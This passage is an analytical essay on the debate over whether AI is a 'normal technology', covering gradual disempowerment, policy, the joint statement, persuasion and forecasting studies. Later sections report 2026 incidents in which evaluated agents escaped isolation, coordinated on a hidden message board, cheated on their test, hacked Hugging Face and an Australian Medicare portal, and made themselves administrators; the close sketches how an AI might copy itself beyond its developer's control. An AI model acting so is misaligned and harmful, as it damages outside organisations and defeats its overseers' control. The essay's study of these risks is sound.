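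An AI system acting for itself would need even less. Cotra separates the question of when AI will have taken over every job from the question of where it will first have explosive consequences. The first depends on the most cautious users, since hospitals and courts will hold out longest, but a few reckless users or criminals could determine the second. Ding's theory concerns how well a whole economy uses a technology, so it hardly applies to these few users. Narayanan replied by asking for specific harmful uses. He thought defences were good in cybersecurity but not against pandemics, for which governments are unprepared with or without AI.

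### Slowly and visibly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain power slowly and in plain view. These are separate claims, and earlier technologies have combined them in different ways:

| | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors | Social media changed its users' lives in ways that researchers still dispute |
| Fast | ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months | A company's internal models improve and it publishes nothing |

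The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares social media with transport. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually trace the crash to the fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. It is harder to tell whether a recommendation algorithm is to blame when a teenager who uses social media becomes depressed. Millions of people could see social media spreading without being able to tell what effects it was having. The authors expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

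Narayanan and Kapoor also think a technology's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. In the guide, they call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say it was mostly wrong about society, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Hardly anyone expected so many people to use chatbots as companions. If people can't foresee such effects, slow diffusion helps only when someone notices them early.

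Noticing them requires measurement, and the two authors admit that current measurements are poor. Experts still disagree about things they could in principle observe, such as how fast AI is spreading. According to the guide, people may not know whether someone has built artificial general intelligence, even after it happens. The two authors plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things.

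Many of those measurements would have to come from AI companies. Cotra worried that companies might use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so that it would have little effect on the outside world until late in the process and then a large effect all at once. Narayanan found this unlikely, because he thinks AI must learn much of what it needs from customers. But he supported requiring companies to disclose how they use AI internally. He considered this much less intrusive than restricting open models, which anyone can download and run.

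The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also asks governments to monitor how people use AI and what goes wrong. It points out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news reports, so it misses failures that no journalist heard of. Such a database would be especially likely to miss a gradual shift of decisions from people to machines, because there would be no single incident to report.

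### Losing control one decision at a time

Even a slow change that everyone can see may be hard to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system seizing it. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence even between elections. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, institutions need people less, and a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

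Competition drives the process. Suppose a bank charges £100 for a service that costs it £96. A rival with the same costs lets AI make most of its decisions, which cuts its costs by 5% to £91.20, and lowers its price to £95. The rival still makes £3.80 per customer, but the first bank would lose £1 per customer if it matched the price. The first bank's directors may prefer human judgement, but they must hand most decisions to AI too or lose their customers.

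Each step is voluntary, and the bank can disclose it publicly, but going back becomes harder over time. After ten years, the people who knew how to assess a loan have retired or changed jobs. The bank would have to train new staff and accept higher costs and worse decisions for years, while its competitors did neither. Even if every bank preferred to have people make the decisions, none could afford to go back alone.

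A government could require all banks to keep people in charge, but governments compete too, and a country with such a law might grow more slowly than its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues also expect changes in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying, and AI-generated media can shape what voters think of them. Citizens would then be trying to reverse the process through institutions that had already become less responsive to them.

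The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that strengthens the trend but none that weakens it, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they expect, so depositors who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. People who expect AI to take their livelihoods may likewise organise long before it could. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI.

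The history of nuclear power supports this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor note that fear of local accidents produced a backlash in many countries that severely limited its use. But the opponents of nuclear power were voters and taxpayers whom governments needed. Workers can threaten to strike only while employers depend on their work, so resistance to AI would probably be strongest early on, before most people felt much harm. Jedlička describes how resistance could arise but doesn't estimate its strength, and expects it to make the future more turbulent, not necessarily safer.

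Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, slow-building systemic risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy are far more important than an AI takeover. They attribute these risks to people and companies that use AI for their own ends, and doubt that the risks threaten humanity's existence.

They also give reasons why people would keep control. In their view, a business that lets AI complete ever larger tasks without supervision will understand less of what happens and run more risk, which will discourage it from handing over too much. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Businesses have also competed at the expense of safety before. Steamboat owners, meatpackers and mine operators all cut corners until regulation ended the practice by making them bear the costs.

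This reply is convincing for harms that a court can trace to a company. But it is hard to hold anyone liable for a loss of human influence, since no single automated loan causes it and no customer could sue over it. The regulators who ended earlier races also answered to governments that depended on their citizens. And people can supervise AI without being in control of it. Cotra described companies whose chief executives are formally in charge but have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do. Narayanan replied that the world is "definitely headed" there, but he was not sure it was a safety risk and likened it to companies' dependence on the internet. He thought that nobody can usefully reason today about a world of companies run entirely by AI.

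The comparison with the internet doesn't address Cotra's worry, because the internet doesn't make decisions for the companies that depend on it. The decades Narayanan expects are also less of a safeguard if reversing course gets harder each year, and people would see the least reason to act in the early years, when they had the most time.

### Resilience or limits on development

Each camp thinks the other's policies could do harm if the forecast behind them is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate how people use AI and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Many of their proposals would help whichever camp is right, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory accident reporting, and support for defenders who adopt AI. They also recommend competition, open models and several regulators instead of one, and admit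 that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects what it calls nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as development licences, export controls and bans on open models. It argues that such policies would fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Enforcement would therefore need more and more surveillance. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also have less access to the models they need to study.

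Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the reasoning behind such limits. Advocates often multiply the probability of catastrophe by how bad it would be, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for the probability, since there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate it from. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They think a government that restricts people's freedom because of such a risk will lose legitimacy.

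In his AI Futures Project reply, Alexander argues that uncertainty is not a reason to wait. He points out that Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider nuclear war a speculative risk, even though the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. He also recalls early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus and others thought a pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. He says the best time to act had passed by the time the evidence satisfied everyone.

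Both camps fear mistakes that nobody can undo. A developer can't recall the copies of an open model, so a government that later discovered a danger could do little about those copies. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but by then the few companies that benefited from it may be powerful enough to block the repeal. Which mistake seems worse depends mostly on how likely one thinks it is that an AI system could gain power on its own.

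Narayanan opposes limits but might make an exception. Cotra asked him what he would do if a trial showed that AI could help untrained teenagers make a dangerous virus. He said he would rather control access to the materials, but he could imagine supporting some version of a pause if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the capability from attackers.

The AI Futures Project set out its own remedy in July 2026 in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *Plan A* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. Spreading power answers one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main objections to limits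 on development. A verified ban would still require the kind of international coordination they consider unrealistic, although Narayanan now wants rules against closed loops of AI research.

### The joint statement

The November 2025 statement in Asterisk grew out of a workshop that July, where participants looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought together Kapoor and Narayanan with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Much of the statement depends on the term "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, act independently and work with others at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

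All five agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks gradually as they come to trust it. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor would then consider their view to have failed or to be no longer useful. They don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from the real world and could not be developed entirely in a laboratory. The other three gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035.

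On policy, the statement is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of withholding power. The signatories want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They say current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. The *AI 2027* signatories add in a footnote that it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once there is rigorous evidence that a system is safe. They also believe that outside controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they see the rule as a way to gain time to solve alignment.

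The *AI 2027* side in turn accepts that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its strengths and weaknesses by using it. The whole group supports independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They say that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it, which would require companies to report new capabilities and safety incidents quickly. The statement does not mention open models or a pause, and it does not say what a government should do if it discovers a secret acceleration.

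## Large effects without wide adoption

Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power between states within a few years, without spreading through any economy. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and nobody has used one in war since. Only nine countries have them. People did not have to adopt the weapons to be affected by them, whether they were in Hiroshima or later lived under the threat of nuclear war.

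The argument from slow adoption assumes that AI will have large effects only once it is widely used. Nuclear weapons had their impact without wide use, though someone still had to drop the bombs. The assumption usually holds in a hospital, where an AI system can't help patients until the staff have learnt to work with it. But the target of a weapon can't delay its effects by being slow to adopt it.

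A large effect can fall well short of domination. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but in those years it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. A few people with a bomb can destroy a city, but they can't reliably use that threat to get the cooperation of the millions of people needed to govern a country.

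### Which uses of AI resemble a weapon

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare accidents with ordinary AI products to nuclear power. They think people who compare AI to nuclear weapons often choose the wrong nuclear technology. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and a country with unsafe power stations mostly harmed itself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by neglecting AI safety. This reasoning works for a hospital that buys a bad diagnostic tool, but not for an attack, because the attacker intends to harm someone else.

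In their 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan write that governments could restrict nuclear weapons because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Even so, enforcement took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, so they expect any attempt to keep it in a few hands to erode constantly. That is a good reason not to copy nuclear policy, but it also means more people could get hold of AI that could be used as a weapon.

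How closely a use of AI resembles a weapon depends partly on what the attacker needs besides the model. A biological attack requires materials and laboratory work, so the two authors want defences where people buy and order what they need. A cyberattack may require only a network connection. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, calls cyberoffence an urgent risk because its unusual properties let agents carry it out autonomously.

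Military AI is the largest case they leave open. They excluded it from the original argument, but in September 2026 they listed it among the specific risks that need investment in defences.

A general can order soldiers to use a targeting system, but they must still learn to recognize its errors. An army would also have to buy drones and build secure networks before a better model could change much on a battlefield. A cyber unit of a few hundred specialists would need far less. One state could therefore gain a large military lead while its own economy still made little use of AI. Jeffrey Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because they concern economic power over decades.

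### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran inside isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than the company's public products have. OpenAI had authorised the models to attack practice targets there, but not to use the internet or attack anyone else's systems. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the tests.

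METR (2026) investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another research organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board. Hundreds of agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage.

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the test also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into another company did not help them pass.

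Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached systems used by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service, which OpenAI did not name. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems.

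Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI took longer to understand the activity on its own systems. One of its teams had seen an agent use the message board in late May, and had also seen agents go online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI began to investigate the main activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It linked the activity to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

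Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two research organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore did not cover the missed warnings in May and June. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI redacted some important information and that the investigators did not see the company's own report before publication.

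### The Australian Medicare portal

A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent with a much more ordinary task had broken into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance.

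The known damage was slight. The agent read some of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise but called the incident unacceptable.

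It took more than three months for the public to find out:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
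| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learnt of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It took four more weeks to tell the Australians, and did so by writing to an address meant for tips from the public. Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay. But the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and he said the investigation would examine why.

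The number of runs also matters. If only one run in a hundred million broke into an outside system, a billion runs would still produce ten break-ins. One company can therefore affect many outsiders with a model it has never released.

### Small harm, found late

Slow adoption could not have protected either organisation, because the agents did not need permission from those they affected. The incidents also show that such effects can stay hidden for weeks. However, the incidents do not refute the claim that large effects require wide use, because the harm found so far was small.

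The agents did not gain lasting control of anything. They depended throughout on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and the company stopped the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible. The agents also interfered with one another. More worryingly, shutting them down would not by itself have undone what they had done. During a separate test on 19 July, another internal model found access that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator.

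The incidents challenge the idea that organisations can learn about an AI system safely by extending trust to it in stages, because these agents caused harm while OpenAI was still finding out what they could do. In the September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

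They nevertheless think the incidents support their expectation that danger will grow gradually and people will notice it in time. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is a fair reading of the Hugging Face attack but less convincing for the Medicare portal incident, which was not yet public when the essay appeared. Nobody in Australia had noticed that agent's traces, so it didn't need to hide them. The government found out because OpenAI searched its own records and belatedly reported what it found, which a criminal would not have done.

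### Defences outside the model

People drew very different conclusions from the reports of rogue agents. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argued that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. Many cybersecurity specialists thought that OpenAI had simply been negligent. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the specialists that known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they don't believe existing methods will be enough as agents improve. They want to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and they think extra money would achieve more if companies spent it on controlling agents than on alignment.

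Since 2025 they have argued that the main defences against misuse must lie "downstream" of the model, at the places where an attack would do its damage. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a misleading message to get someone's password. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a sender planning an advertising campaign from one planning a fraud, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still protect people. They expect the same defences to work against misaligned AI, because a well-protected server is harder to break into whatever the intruder's motive.

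Hugging Face had such a defence, and it worked reasonably well. The company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. But it could not use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic for this and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that if developers make their models useless for finding security flaws, defenders lose a valuable tool while determined attackers train their own. If safety restrictions were the reason Hugging Face could not use those models, the episode supports that warning.

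But Hugging Face is an AI company with unusual expertise, whereas Services Australia's security staff checked the inbox for tips once a day. Every possible target needs downstream defences, and these spread only as fast as organisations adopt them. If 99% of 100,000 organisations quickly repaired a newly discovered flaw, 1,000 would still be exposed.

They suggest the Morris worm as an analogy for what may be about to happen. A graduate student released the program in 1988, and by a common estimate it infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. One person disrupted the work of thousands, but they recovered within days. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most cybercriminals find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in. That difficulty gives less protection against a hostile state or a reckless agent, because an attacker who only wants to cause damage doesn't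 need a victim who will pay a ransom.

### Persuasion

AI persuasion also affects people who have not adopted AI themselves, and one operator could run any number of conversations at once. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They meant strong human opponents, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

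They base both predictions on "irreducible error", the error that no amount of skill can remove because it comes from chance. They think human performance is already close to that limit. They don't specify how large a lead would be meaningful, and they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in a long conversation.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford tested AI against skilled persuaders. The AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Debate champions and canvassers are trained humans, so the study covers much of the comparison that the prediction calls for, although it may not have tested teams with tools. The donation result is also hard to reconcile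 with the idea that human persuaders are near the limit of persuasiveness, at least for donations.

The prediction could still be right, because a donation may not be an act against self-interest. Donors give up money, but they may get something they value in return, as people who buy concert tickets do. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to the earlier study with the £20 bonus. Researchers could get better evidence by asking donors later whether they regretted the gift, or by testing whether AI can get people to support a cause they had said they opposed.

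Even so, the result matters for harmful persuasion if some of the donors regret giving. Suppose an AI system persuades 30 people in 100 to give, a canvasser persuades 10 in 100, and one donor in ten regrets it in both groups. The AI has then caused three regretted gifts and the canvasser one, so the AI leads by the same ratio for acts against self-interest as for gifts overall. The lead would disappear only if the AI's donors were much less likely to regret giving.

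Persuading an engineer to hand over a password is much harder than persuading someone to donate, because the engineer may expect manipulation and could lose her job. But an attacker who can send messages cheaply doesn't need to persuade the typical engineer. If one message in 10,000 worked, a million messages would produce 100 passwords.

### Forecasting

An AI system has also won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, against human competitors. This is weak evidence against the other prediction. The cup covers more than geopolitics, and beating individual entrants is easier than beating a trained team with its own tools. Luck can also decide a single tournament if the best forecasters are similarly skilled.

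Suppose every event in a tournament has a true probability of 70%. On each question, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster always says 70%, and her average penalty is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

This is the irreducible error. A forecaster who always says 60% has an average penalty of 0.22, within 5% of the best possible score. Over 50 independent questions, he would beat the perfect forecaster about 22% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take around 230 questions.

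Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans, like the second forecaster, have almost no room to improve. Scott Alexander doubts this. A single forecasting cup can't settle the question, because nobody knows the true probabilities, so the remaining room can't be calculated. If AI kept winning by growing margins against the best human teams, Alexander would be right.

A small lead in forecasting could be valuable even if the two authors are right about the limit. Suppose an investment fund knows that a candidate's chances are 70% and not 60%, and can buy contracts for 60p that pay £1 if the candidate wins. It would make an average profit of 10p on each one, and nobody else would need to know that it had a better forecast. Most newspaper readers would gain little from the same information. The fund would still need money to invest and people willing to sell.

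### Sorting the cases

To judge whether slow adoption would limit an effect, one can ask who has to consent, how much access the AI or its user needs, and whether the effect lasts if other people stop cooperating. The answers differ a lot between cases:

| Case | Who has to consent | Access needed | Does it last without cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the legal profession | Firms, clients, courts and regulators | Client files and a role in decisions | No |
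| AI raises money for a charity | Each donor | A way to contact people | The gift does, but the next one needs consent again |
| A fund trades on a secret forecast | The people it trades with | Capital and a market | The profit does |
| Agents break into a company | Nobody at the company | A network connection and a weak defence | Stolen data stay stolen, but the company can shut the agents out |
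| Someone uses AI to design a biological weapon | None of the victims | Materials and laboratory work | Yes |
| An army uses AI in war | Its own government and commanders | Weapons, networks and trained staff | Destruction does, but ruling a country needs cooperation |

The argument that slow adoption limits AI's impact is strongest for the legal profession, where many people can refuse to take part at every stage. Slow adoption offers almost no protection against a biological attack, where safety depends on controlling materials and limiting the spread of disease. In the other cases, it may restrict one requirement for a large effect without affecting the rest. For example, a bank can refuse to use AI and still lose money to a criminal who uses it.

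Attacks that don't require wide adoption of AI can become more harmful as institutions integrate it. A break-in at a hospital, for example, does more damage if the intruder can take over an AI system that already sets doses and orders drugs.

A decisive strategic advantage would require an effect that others could neither refuse nor later reverse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need its consent, but they relied on computers that OpenAI controlled. An AI system that copied itself to computers its developer could not control would no longer have that weakness, but it would still need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips. It would have to get these from people who either did not know they were helping an AI system or did not mind.
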